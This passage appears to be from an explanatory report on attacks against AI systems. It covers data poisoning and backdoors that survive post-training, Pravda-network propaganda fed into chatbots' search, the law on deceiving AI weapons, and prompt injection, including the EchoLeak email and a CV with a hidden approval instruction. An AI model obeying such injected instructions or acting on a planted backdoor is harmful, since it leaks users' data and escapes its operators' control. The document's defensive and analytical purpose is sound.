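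Larger models kept more of this backdoor, whereas larger models in the experiments by Graf and colleagues kept less of the planted preference. This may be because clean post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which can correct a general preference, but no examples of the trigger, so the model doesn't learn to ignore it. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the computing power to check.

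### Defences against poisoning

A dataset's publisher can stop the trick with expired domains by including a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, but three datasets released later did not include them. Checking hashes also excludes pictures that someone has only resized. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in a random order, or waiting long enough for editors to undo false edits.

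Developers can also exclude known propaganda sites from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered out the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. They knew of no earlier developers who had filtered out Russian state propaganda.

However, the network keeps adding domains, and the same claims appear elsewhere. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders judged 2,183 search results in nine languages. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda, because many were on mainstream sites. Language models that read the pages did better, and the best scored 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed propaganda and false alarms. Smaller models often flagged pages that only discussed a propaganda claim, so filtering with them could remove articles that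 debunk it.

Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or treating them with more suspicion than the rest of a page. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes another defence, in which a second model rewrites the training text. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, it removed gibberish and other unnatural text, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. Rewriting therefore works better against crude backdoors than against propaganda, which already reads like normal writing.

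Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the finished model. But the defender may have to find a few hundred documents among billions without knowing the trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run and to limit what the agent can do. These measures work whatever the trigger is and also help against prompt injection.

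They don't help when the harm is a false answer. For live search, Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search engines warn chatbots when a question falls into a data void, and that news organisations help fill such voids. The researchers also looked at the 30 answers that linked to a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim. About two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation outlets or campaigns, but only one answer explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. The other third presented the network's articles as one side of "conflicting reports".

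## Who is responsible when a deceived weapon hits civilians

When an army deceives an enemy's AI weapon, the weapon may kill civilians, and lawyers disagree about which side then counts as the attacker. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, illustrates the problem with an invented case in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024). An army called Alpha occupies a town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns. Its enemy, Beta, 3D-prints turtle figurines with a pattern that makes the guns' software classify them as rifles, much as Athalye and colleagues did with a real classifier. A vendor hands out the turtles at the market, and the guns shoot dozens of villagers on their way home.

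Alpha's guns fired the shots, although they had never before misidentified a villager as a soldier. Beta caused the deaths without firing or controlling a weapon. Kwik fears that each side will call the other the attacker, and that neither will take the precautions the law requires of an attacker. Most legal writing on military AI had dealt with the duties of the weapon's user before *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) proposed a test for when the deceiver takes on an attacker's duties.

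### What the law requires of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Using an object to deceive an AI system is not violent in itself, and neither is using malware, so lawyers increasingly judge such acts by their effects. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, counts an operation as an attack if it foreseeably kills or injures people or damages objects.

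An attacker must check that the target is military and do everything feasible to reduce harm to civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, it must also not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A party whose action is not an attack has lighter duties. It must take constant care to spare civilians, so it may not trick a weapon when this would obviously make the weapon attack a crowded street, but it doesn't have to apply the proportionality rule.

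A breach by one side doesn't excuse the other from its own duties. Even if Beta is the attacker, Alpha must monitor its guns, make them hard to deceive and intervene when they go wrong.

The treaty permits deception through ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. If a ruse makes a bomb miss, the side that dropped the bomb normally remains the attacker. But the treaty forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy through perfidy, which means abusing the enemy's trust in the protections of the law. The classic example is pretending to surrender and then opening fire.

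### Kwik's test

Kwik started from the Oslo Manual (2020), a non-binding guide by another group of experts. Under its rules, a hacker who takes over a weapon is responsible for how it is then used. Someone who only interferes with a weapon is responsible if they direct it at targets of their choice, or intend it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. But if they merely foresee that it will fire indiscriminately, the weapon's user remains the attacker.

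Kwik argues that foreseeing the harm should be enough when the weapon uses AI. Even a careful user often can't detect an adversarial pattern before the weapon reacts to it, so the deceiver may be the only one in a position to prevent the harm. His test comes down to four steps:

1. Establish what the deceiver wants the weapon to do. It might hit its own side, hit civilians, waste shots on anything at all, overlook something, or simply malfunction.
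2. If the deceiver wants the weapon to hit its own side or civilians, the deception is an attack.
3. If the deceiver has no such aim, ask whether they could reasonably foresee death, injury or damage. If they could, the deception is still an attack, and they have an attacker's duties.
4. If they could not, the weapon's user remains the attacker and the deceiver has only the lighter duties.

### A hidden soldier, a misread building and a poisoned model

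If a soldier wears a patch that makes an autonomous tank overlook him, Kwik doesn't count this as an attack, because the patch makes the tank less violent. The same would apply to the stripes on Russian trucks if they only hide the trucks. Some lawyers might argue that seriously weakening an enemy's forces is itself an attack. Accepting that argument would change little in practice, since hiding a soldier adds hardly any risk to civilians.

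The result is different if Beta hangs banners on an apartment block and the banners make Alpha's drones classify the building as a military target. If Beta wants the residents dead, perhaps to turn the public against Alpha, it is attacking civilians and may be committing a war crime. Kwik puts the turtles in this category. If Beta only wants the drones to waste ammunition and doesn't care what they hit, it is still the attacker under Kwik's test, because it can foresee that people will die.

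The Oslo Manual would probably lead to the same answer for the banners, since Beta chose the building. The two approaches differ if Beta uses a pattern that makes the drones detect tanks all over town. Beta then has no particular target in mind but can expect some shots to hit civilians. Kwik would consider Beta the attacker, but under the Oslo Manual that would be true only if Beta intended the indiscriminate fire.

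Kwik compares this kind of deception to a British ruse in the Second World War. Britain fed Germany false intelligence reports, and German aircraft mistakenly bombed civilian neighbourhoods. He presumes the British wanted to draw the bombs away from the Germans' real targets. If foreseeable harm were enough to make any deceiver an attacker, Britain might count as an attacker of its own citizens. Kwik limits his test to attacks on AI because the user often can't detect them. That reason needs more support, because the Germans couldn't easily detect a good false report either.

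Poisoning is harder to classify. Suppose Beta tampers with Alpha's training data so that some future weapon becomes less accurate. Beta doesn't know where or when Alpha will use the weapon, or what mistakes the weapon will make. Kwik thinks such an operation is usually not an attack, because too much depends on Alpha's later decisions and Alpha has time to test the weapon. Beta may still have breached its duty of constant care.

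More specific poisoning can qualify as an attack. If the weapon protects convoys from ambushes and the poisoning makes it fail in cities, Beta can expect it to shoot civilians. A backdoor is the form of poisoning most likely to qualify, because Beta chooses when to present the trigger and what the weapon will then do.

The test gives a poisoner some reason not to find out what the model will do, because ignorance reduces their duties. The word "reasonably" limits this incentive, since the test also covers harm the poisoner should have foreseen. Alpha's responsibility depends on how careful it was. It may have breached its duties if it trained the weapon on data from unsafe sources, but it is harder to blame if a skilled enemy got past reasonable checks.

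In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore points out that states mostly poison data before a war, when the law of armed conflict does not yet apply. Harm during a later war does not bring the earlier act under that law, so Kwik's test would not apply to most poisoning. White proposes using the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that invokes humanity and public conscience in cases the rules don't cover. He concedes that most lawyers think this clause also applies only in war, and that it provides no detailed rules.

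### Boothby's response

In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, is more lenient towards the deceiver. He sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy's missile and uses it to cause harm. If it only deflects the missile, without directing it at another target, the side that fired it probably remains the attacker. Boothby leaves the many cases in between open and hopes that a larger project on defences against military AI, for which Kwik has received funding, will clarify them.

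In earlier work, Boothby called such a deflection a "parry". The defender turns the violence away from its intended target but doesn't use the missile as its own weapon. The table shows who counts as the attacker under each approach.

| What the deceiver does | Oslo Manual | Boothby | Kwik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes full control of the weapon and causes harm with it | Deceiver | Deceiver | Deceiver |
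| Makes the weapon hit targets the deceiver has chosen | Deceiver | Deceiver, in his earlier work | Deceiver |
| Foresees that the weapon will fire indiscriminately, but doesn't intend it | User | Probably the user | Deceiver |
| Disrupts the weapon and can't foresee the result | User | Probably the user | User |

Suppose soldiers want to confuse a swarm of drones above a town. Kwik would require them to consider first whether the drones' stray shots would do excessive harm to the residents. On Boothby's view, they probably don't have to, though they must still take constant care. Kwik's approach protects the residents better, but it places a heavy demand on soldiers who may have only seconds to save themselves.

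Both approaches depend on what the deceiver intended or knew, which is hard to prove. Kwik suggests inferring it from how the attack works. A backdoor, for example, gives the attacker so much control that its effect was almost certainly intentional. A deceiver can quickly remove a pattern after it has fooled the weapon, so investigators would often need the weapon's records, which its user holds. Kwik accepts that evidence will often be missing and writes that his test mainly helps armies that want to know their duties before they act.

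### Can a machine be the victim of perfidy?

A pattern that makes a weapon overlook a soldier resembles camouflage. One that makes the weapon classify him as a Red Cross worker looks more like perfidy, at least if he uses the deception to kill, injure or capture someone. But the treaty refers to an adversary's "confidence" and what the adversary is led to "believe", so it may not cover deceiving a classifier, which has no beliefs.

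The Tallinn Manual 2.0 considers a similar case, in which an enemy kills someone by sending a false signal to their pacemaker. Most of its experts thought this would be perfidy even though it deceived only a device. Price (2020) sided with the minority, arguing that only a person can trust or believe. He added that other rules already protect medical computer systems and ban misuse of the red cross emblem, so there was no need to extend the rule on perfidy to machines.

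In 2024, Kwik also preferred to require a human victim, but he has since changed his position. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), which he wrote with White and Dora Velenczei for Articles of War, describes a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts the codes of a medical convoy. An enemy AI system holds its fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill people. The three argue that this is already perfidy, because the deceiver exploited the system's legally required response to a protected signal.

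Their best argument is that a weapon programmed to spare ambulances can be fooled by a false one, so if the law allowed this trick, armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore medical signals. Price could reply that the rules on emblems already prevent this. But an attacker might use a pattern that people see as random noise and the enemy's AI classifies as a medical convoy. Such a pattern contains no emblem, so those rules might not cover it.

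Proving perfidy would still be difficult. The soldier with the patch may know only that the tank doesn't shoot at him, not whether its software labels him a medic, a civilian or a bush. If he doesn't know the label, he can hardly intend to abuse the protection it gives. Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a weapon falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military building and cancel its attack. He at first thinks this isn't human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger.

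### How the law treats hackers and jammers

The law is clearest when a hacker takes over a weapon, because control passes from one side to the other. A deceived weapon makes a bad decision while still under its user's control, so responsibility is harder to assign.

According to Price, the majority view is that data are not an "object" in the legal sense, so a cyber operation that only deletes or changes data does not count as damaging an object. On this view, poisoning a training set would be an attack only if it foreseeably led to violence. At a workshop described in NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026), Thanapat Chatinakrob argued that data should have the same protection as physical infrastructure if they serve a comparable function.

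Jamming is the closest comparison with documented cases. It blocks the satellite or radio signals a drone relies on, while spoofing replaces satellite signals with false ones. In March 2026, Ukrainian drones heading for Russian oil ports crashed in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, probably because of Russian electronic warfare, according to OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026). One of them hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. In May, another exploded at an oil storage site in Latvia.

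Michael Schmitt and Klaudia Klonowska, writing about these incidents in Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, raise the possibility that jamming forced a drone to rely on its onboard AI, which then mistook the Latvian site for a Russian one. If so, neither side chose the target. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia diverted the drones deliberately, but the German political foundation KAS considers navigation errors more likely in most such cases.

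Schmitt and Klonowska regard defensive jamming as lawful under the law of armed conflict, but conclude that Russia still violated the sovereignty of the Baltic states, because violating sovereignty doesn't require intent. It is less clear whether Russia used force against them. Schmitt and Klonowska think a use of force requires some purpose, but that ignoring a known risk could be enough. The rules on sovereignty and force protect countries outside the war. They don't settle who the attacker is when a jammed weapon kills civilians inside the war zone, though in Boothby's view the jammer would usually be parrying.

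Schmitt was more cautious in *Drones Over Europe*, a Just Security article he wrote with Tsvetelina van Benthem. They warn that if creating a foreseeable risk were enough to count as using force against a neighbouring country, Ukraine might be doing so whenever it fired air defence missiles near the border, even to protect its own civilians. A similar objection applies to Kwik's test, which could discourage armies from using a defence whenever they can foresee stray shots. But his test would require them only to weigh the risk to civilians first, not to give up the defence.

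### The expert manual and the silence of governments

The main attempt to set out how existing law applies to military AI is the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, a project of the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. Schmitt leads the project with Sean Watts, and Klonowska manages it. Drafting began on 15 January 2025 and should continue into 2027, and NUS CIL gives 2028 as the year of publication.

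Kwik is one of the manual's drafters, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*, and Watts has named weaknesses in AI systems as one of the project's four main challenges. The manual may not settle the disagreement between Kwik and Boothby. It won't be binding, and Watts told the Singapore workshop that it should record a range of reasonable views rather than promote one. NATO's cyber defence centre is preparing a separate book on AI, cyber operations and the law of armed conflict, according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026).

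No government seems to have published a position on who counts as the attacker when someone deceives an AI weapon. In 2024, Kwik wrote that many states had warned that military AI needs protection from countermeasures, but that few had examined how particular rules would apply to them. The nearest official statements concern cyber operations. Australia considers the "intended or reasonably expected" consequences of a cyber operation when deciding whether it is a use of force. That wording is close to Kwik's test, although Australia applies it to a different legal question.

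## How these attacks differ from ordinary cyber operations

Lawyers find it harder to assign responsibility for a deceived weapon than for a hacked one, because the deceiver never takes control of it. In 2019, Comiter compared attacks on AI with ordinary cyber threats and likewise argued that the attacker doesn't have to break in. He also argued that physical objects can now be used to attack, and that nobody can patch the weakness because it comes from the way AI systems learn.

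He concluded from this that the United States should develop such attacks as weapons. He also thought the usual reason for telling a manufacturer about a flaw mostly disappears when the flaw is in an AI system. Both conclusions depend heavily on the claim that nobody can patch the weakness.

### A flaw without a mistake

Most software flaws begin with a mistake, such as a programmer forgetting to check an input, which an attacker then exploits. Once someone finds the mistake, the developer corrects a few lines of code and sends the correction, called a patch, to every user.

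An AI model can be vulnerable even if its developers made no mistakes and nobody tampered with their data. It learns from examples, and no set of examples covers every input the model will receive. Comiter therefore argued that a strong IT department and long passwords won't prevent these attacks.

Attempts to remove the weakness have required a lot of extra training and made models less accurate. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle noise. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Attacks still worked more than half the time. A defence against one attack can also make another easier. For instance, a defence that stops an enemy from hiding a tank may make it easier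 to cause the system to detect tanks where there are none.

Comiter overstated the contrast with ordinary security, though. He counted user errors among the flaws that people can correct, but companies have warned their staff about phishing for decades and phishing still works. The Binance thieves got in by deceiving an engineer with a fake job interview, which a software patch can't prevent. Some flaws in ordinary computers are also hard to fix. Fixes for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown took a long time to arrive and reduced computers' performance.

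### Fixing one attack or all of them

Developers can often stop a particular attack on a model, though they can't yet stop every one. In RAND's simulation, retraining restored almost all the accuracy a radar detector had lost to reflectors. Tesla said an update had fixed the flaw that let stickers steer a car into the wrong lane, and Microsoft closed the route that EchoLeak used to get data out of Copilot.

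Retraining is a weaker remedy than a good software patch. A patch can remove a mistake for every input, whereas retraining a detector on examples of reflectors teaches it only about similar reflectors. Developers can then show that known attacks fail, but they can't show that new ones will also fail.

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, report on a workshop that CSET and Stanford University held in July 2022 for experts from industry, universities and government. They describe four differences between flaws in AI and flaws in ordinary software:

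- An AI flaw arises from the interaction between the data and the training method, so developers often can't predict it before they have trained the model.
- A fix may require expensive retraining and make the model worse at its normal work, or there may be no fix.
- A flaw may disappear when the developer next updates the model, or exist only in one customer's version of it.
- People disagree about what counts as a flaw. Someone who wears sunglasses makes face recognition harder, but may only want to keep the sun out of their eyes.

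The third difference can hurt both attackers and defenders. An attacker may spend months developing a pattern that stops working after a routine update. Defenders can't easily tell which users are at risk. Security teams usually check which version of a program is on each computer, but Lohn and Hoffman point out that this doesn't work if each user's model has adapted to its owner's face or voice.

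Developers sometimes choose not to fix a known error in a model. OpenAI found an error that affected GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, but judged it too minor to justify correcting the data and retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

### Why prompt injection has no equivalent of a safe query

The best support for Comiter's claim comes from prompt injection, an attack he did not discuss. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared it with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's input directly into a command, the visitor can type SQL instead of, say, a name, and the database will execute it.

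Developers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can't treat anything the visitor types as a command. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to judge a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Developers can make the attack less likely to work if they label the CV as data or train the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions, but they can't rule it out. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

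He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can correct an ordinary program that is a confused deputy, but with a language model he advises them to assume that the confusion will happen and to limit the damage. A model reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

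A system can therefore be safer than the model inside it. CaMeL, which David C cites as an early example of protection through design, limits what an injected instruction can do. It does not make either of its two models better at detecting such instructions. Comiter also recommended limiting what depends on AI, so his claim that nobody can patch the weakness is best read as a claim about models.

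### Objects as weapons

Comiter wrote that physical objects could now be used in cyberattacks "for the first time", though his own report opens with a deception from 1944. Before the D-Day landings, the Allies placed inflatable tanks across the English Channel from Calais, and German analysts who studied aerial photographs mistook them for an invasion force.

Armies have long used decoys such as inflatable tanks to fool the people who interpret images. A program may now do the interpreting, so an attacker can compute a pattern that fools the program but looks to people like a few stickers. Tyres, stripes and mannequins are closer to inflatable tanks, since nobody needs a computer to design them.

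Attacks that use physical objects change what a defender has to protect. A company can guard its servers and control who logs in, but a carmaker can't guard every road sign or keep the public away from its cars' cameras, which have to view public streets.

### When a break-in helps

An attacker can fool an AI system without breaking into it, as Comiter rightly argued. In The Cipher Brief in 2025, a former leader of the CIA's digital transformation gave the hypothetical example of a drone that mistakes military vehicles for civilian infrastructure because of a pattern on the vehicles. Such an attack would require no hacking, though RAND's outdoor test shows how difficult it is in practice.

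Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones for an attacker who has already broken in. They explain that the intruder can change a model's weights directly, slow it down or flood it with false alarms. These methods are familiar, but the intruder may be using them to make the AI give wrong answers rather than to steal data or gain further access.

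AI also gives attackers new places to hide ordinary malware. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files could run the attacker's code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. This is an ordinary cyber operation because the attacker doesn't have to fool a model.

Comiter recognised that ordinary cyberattacks and attacks on AI can support each other. An intruder who copies a training set can use it to design an input attack, and one who alters the set can poison the model. Good cybersecurity therefore makes some attacks on AI harder.

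Keeping training data secret can't prevent all attacks on AI systems. If a country trains a model to recognise enemy aircraft by their radar signatures and keeps the data perfectly secret, the enemy can still measure its own aircraft, build a similar dataset and use it to design an attack.

The lack of a break-in also matters in court. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, often requires that the attacker accessed a computer without permission, which someone who puts tape on a sign doesn't do. Musser and colleagues mention another provision, which prohibits damaging a computer and defines damage broadly enough to include impairing a system's integrity. It's unclear how far this covers deceiving a model. The workshop's participants still advised against a new law, because other laws probably already prohibit malicious attacks of this kind and a ban on "AI hacking"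 could cover too much.

### What attackers do in practice

Comiter argued that the difficulty of the mathematics was no reason to dismiss the threat. He pointed out that deepfakes, or realistic fake videos, also rely on advanced methods, yet amateurs made them in large numbers once someone had packaged the methods in an app. Software for computing adversarial examples already existed, and he thought turning it into a one-click tool would be "a weekend project".

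Amateurs now attack AI systems, but mostly without such tools. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against computed attacks. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved an adversarial example or a gradient.

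This evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to Musser and colleagues, the database relies on public reports and focuses on failures and misuse rather than deliberate manipulation. Many security teams also lack the expertise to recognise an attack on a model, and companies rarely share what they find. In the slides for their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered their own question about whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

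Better evidence comes from a commercial phishing detector whose uncertain cases NIST's taxonomy describes. Most of the pages it was uncertain about were simply unlike its training data, and some of the others used decades-old tricks.

The team also described Facebook's spam detection, which combines AI with simpler methods in several layers of checks. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries. Deep learning works best in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which check caught a message. An attack that fools one model may therefore achieve nothing.

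In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winners used 320 queries. The third-placed team used 608 but submitted its solution first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Most contests and papers measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the attackers' time and skill.

Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only 88 were about attacks on machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. The success rates in such research can also be misleading. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on commercial image-recognition services work less well than earlier papers had claimed, some of which gave success rates above 95%.

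In at least one field, network intrusion detection, there is still no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade detection, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). The paper adds that an outsider normally can't see the model's gradients or send it test queries.

These findings suggest that people who attack AI systems, like other criminals, choose the easiest method that works. They don't show that AI systems are safe, because attacks that use a traffic cone, an ordinary sentence in an email or a coat of paint require less skill than gradient-based attacks.

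### An attack like radar jamming

Comiter's argument for building weapons that attack AI systems began with China. He wrote that China might expect the United States to open a war with a fast, overwhelming strike, and might use autonomous weapons to respond faster than people could. If American forces could make those autonomous weapons malfunction, he argued, China's investment in AI would become a weakness. He called this "a modern-day version of radar jamming".

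These attacks resemble jamming in some ways. A jammer also interferes with a sensor from outside, and the effect stops when the jamming does. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, notes that the equipment's range and power limit jamming, which also requires detailed knowledge of the enemy's signals.

That knowledge is harder to get for an attack on AI. An enemy can record a radar's signals in peacetime, but a drone's detector emits nothing that shows how it recognises a tank. The attacker has to capture a drone, steal the model, or build a substitute and hope that what fools it also fools the original. Comiter expected the United States to gain no battlefield experience with these attacks until it was already fighting an advanced enemy, so the first use would also be the first real test.

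An attack on AI has the advantage of often being harder to notice than jamming. Radar operators can often tell that someone is jamming them, but when a detector misses a truck, its operators see only an empty road. The attack may keep working until someone discovers it another way. But using it in public gives the enemy a chance to study it, as photographs of the striped trucks did within days.

Comiter's second argument was that building attacks teaches an army to defend itself, because American forces could use the attacks to test their own systems and make them harder to fool. The Cipher Brief article uses "offensive" in this sense, for teams that attack their own side's AI to find its weaknesses. DARPA says SABER has the same purpose.

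This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can patch the weakness. If a test helps an army make its systems harder to fool, then knowing about an attack helps a defender, and it could help the manufacturer and other users too.

### Should a government disclose a flaw?

When an intelligence agency discovers a software flaw, it can either tell the developer, who can patch it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. Comiter's example is EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers, which the US National Security Agency kept secret. It leaked, and other attackers used it in WannaCry and NotPetya, two highly destructive cyberattacks in 2017.

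Governments have rules for this decision. A November policy from the United States Government (2017) gave priority to disclosure unless there was "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, also discloses by default. *The Equities Process*, from IPCO, the office that oversees British surveillance powers, says GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only for a clear and overriding national security benefit. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes an official who gave a second exception, when disclosure could make users less safe.

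Comiter argued that this dilemma disappears with AI because everyone already knows the systems are vulnerable and nobody can patch them. An enemy that can exploit the weakness will do so whatever the United States does, so keeping an attack secret does the public no harm.

A simple model shows what this argument assumes. Let *L* be the harm if a rival uses the attack, and *p* the chance that it will do so if the government says nothing. Disclosure may raise that chance to *p′*, because it also informs attackers, but it lets defenders avoid a share *f* of the harm. The harm that disclosure prevents is then

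$$V = L\,\big[p - p'(1-f)\big]$$

Suppose *L* is 100, and disclosure raises the rival's chance from 40% to 50%.

| What defenders can do once they know | Share of harm avoided (*f*) | Harm that disclosure prevents (*V*) |
|---|---|---|
| Install a complete patch | 100% | 40 |
| Retrain, add a sensor or restrict the system's use | 30% | 5 |
| Nothing | 0% | −10 |

Comiter's argument requires *f* to be zero, in which case disclosure can only help attackers. With these invented numbers, disclosure does more good than harm once defenders can avoid more than 20% of the damage. The government would still have to compare that benefit with the value of the secret weapon.

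In the published cases, *f* was often well above zero. After Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of ten image datasets how an attacker could poison them, the maintainers of six added a protection. Comiter treats knowledge of a general weakness as if it were knowledge of a particular attack. Everyone knows that a pattern can fool a detector, but few people may know which pattern fools the one in a certain drone, and the drone's makers could use that information.

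Lohn and Hoffman draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the lack of patches. If the manufacturer can't fix a system, its users need to know how much risk they are accepting. Those users can then add an independent sensor, keep sensitive data off a phone that unlocks by face recognition, or stop using the feature. Lohn and Hoffman point out that the UK doesn't disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw in it would bring no security benefit. Applying this rule to AI might leave many users unaware of the danger.

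Lohn and Hoffman also consider publishing a working attack on AI less risky than publishing one on ordinary software, because attacks on AI tend to fail outside the laboratory. That is reasonable for printed patterns but less convincing for prompt injection, which they didn't discuss in 2022. If someone had published a working EchoLeak email before Microsoft fixed the flaw, others could have copied and sent it.

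Comiter allowed one exception to his argument, for attacks so sophisticated that rivals could not devise them alone. Building such an attack creates a danger that rivals will steal it, and he argued that the government should weigh that danger against the weapon's benefits if it or its allies use a similar system. In the model, if a rival's chance of using the attack is 5% without the American weapon and 30% once it exists, building the weapon adds 25 units of expected harm.

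The exception is sensible but hard to apply, because a government has to guess what its rivals can do. Comiter's account also implies that it should rarely apply, since he expected even individuals to be able to attack AI. It fits best where an attack depends on secret access, such as a pattern computed from a stolen model. A rival without the model might not be able to reproduce the pattern, but it could print a copy if the pattern leaked.

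Comiter also raised the newer question of whether to publish defences. Flaws in ordinary software are usually unknown and easy to fix, whereas the flaw in AI is known and has no remedy. He imagined Uyghurs in China wearing special glasses to defeat the state's face recognition. If American researchers found a defence against such glasses, publishing it would help both American police and the Chinese authorities. DARPA has at least partly answered this question in practice, since some of GARD's defensive tools are public.

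### New in kind, or only in its consequences?

Kunertova argues that the risks of military AI resemble existing cyber risks and don't involve a new kind of vulnerability, but that their consequences differ. Once commanders rely on AI to see what is happening and decide what to do, interference with its data or computers can affect whether an alliance is able to act at all. She wrote her report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, which carried out the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist.

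Her evidence comes from published documents, interviews and a closed workshop. The experts thought an enemy would most likely blind the sensors on surveillance aircraft and satellites, feed the AI confusing information, cut undersea cables, or spy on suppliers' laboratories. They considered people the most vulnerable part of military AI, because people fall for phishing, have biases and lose skills when machines do their work. They ranked data and algorithms next and computing hardware last.

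This list supports her argument to some extent, since an enemy could cut a cable or spy on a laboratory whether or not NATO used AI. But it records what experts expect, and Kunertova did not test any system. She also writes that adding AI exposes existing systems to attacks on the model itself, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing is new in kind. In the future she considers most plausible, NATO manages the risks through "disciplined cyber hygiene" and a reliable power supply, but such hygiene would not stop a painted truck from fooling a model.

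Participants in Musser and colleagues' workshop agreed that flaws in AI differ from ordinary ones, but not by enough to justify separate procedures. They wanted to extend the existing systems for reporting and ranking flaws. That may take some work. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

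An email that misleads an AI assistant is much like a phishing email that misleads an employee, and the best protection is similar, which is to limit what either can do alone. But AI flaws differ from software flaws in what engineers can guarantee. Engineers can show that a parameterised query will never execute a visitor's text, but they can't yet give a comparable guarantee for a language model or a detector.

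Kunertova warns that faster decisions leave commanders less time to question the AI's output, and that they may not be able to distinguish foreign interference from an ordinary malfunction. She recommends that NATO keep rehearsed backup systems, which would help whether the cause was interference or malfunction.

### The cases compared

The table compares the main attacks with an ordinary intrusion. Few of them have happened outside tests, so several entries are estimates.

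| Attack | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Reach | Time to a fix | Ease of attribution | Can the attacker tell that it worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape or stickers on a road | The sign or road surface | Which cars misread it | Vulnerable cars that pass | Minutes to remove, once someone notices | Hard, since it looks like vandalism | Yes, by watching the cars |
| Patch that hides a vehicle from the air | The attacker's own vehicle | The detector, the camera and its height | One vehicle | Perhaps hours to retrain, once someone notices | Easy, if someone finds the vehicle | Rarely |
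| Stripes on trucks | The attacker's own trucks | Very little | Every drone with a similar weakness | Days to months | Easy | Rarely |
| Sign that gives a robot orders | A place in the camera's view | What kind of model is likely to read it | Machines that can read the sign | Quick for a partial fix, none for the whole class | Hard, unless someone saw who put it up | Yes, by watching the robot |
| Email to an AI assistant, as in EchoLeak | The victim's email address | How the assistant handles email and links | Potentially every user of the product | One server update for the route, none for the whole class | Hard, if the sender hides well | Yes, when the data arrive |
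| False pages for a chatbot's live search | A website | Which topics have few reliable sources | Anyone who asks about the topic | Immediate for a known site, slow for new ones | Possible, as with the Pravda network | Yes, by asking the chatbot |
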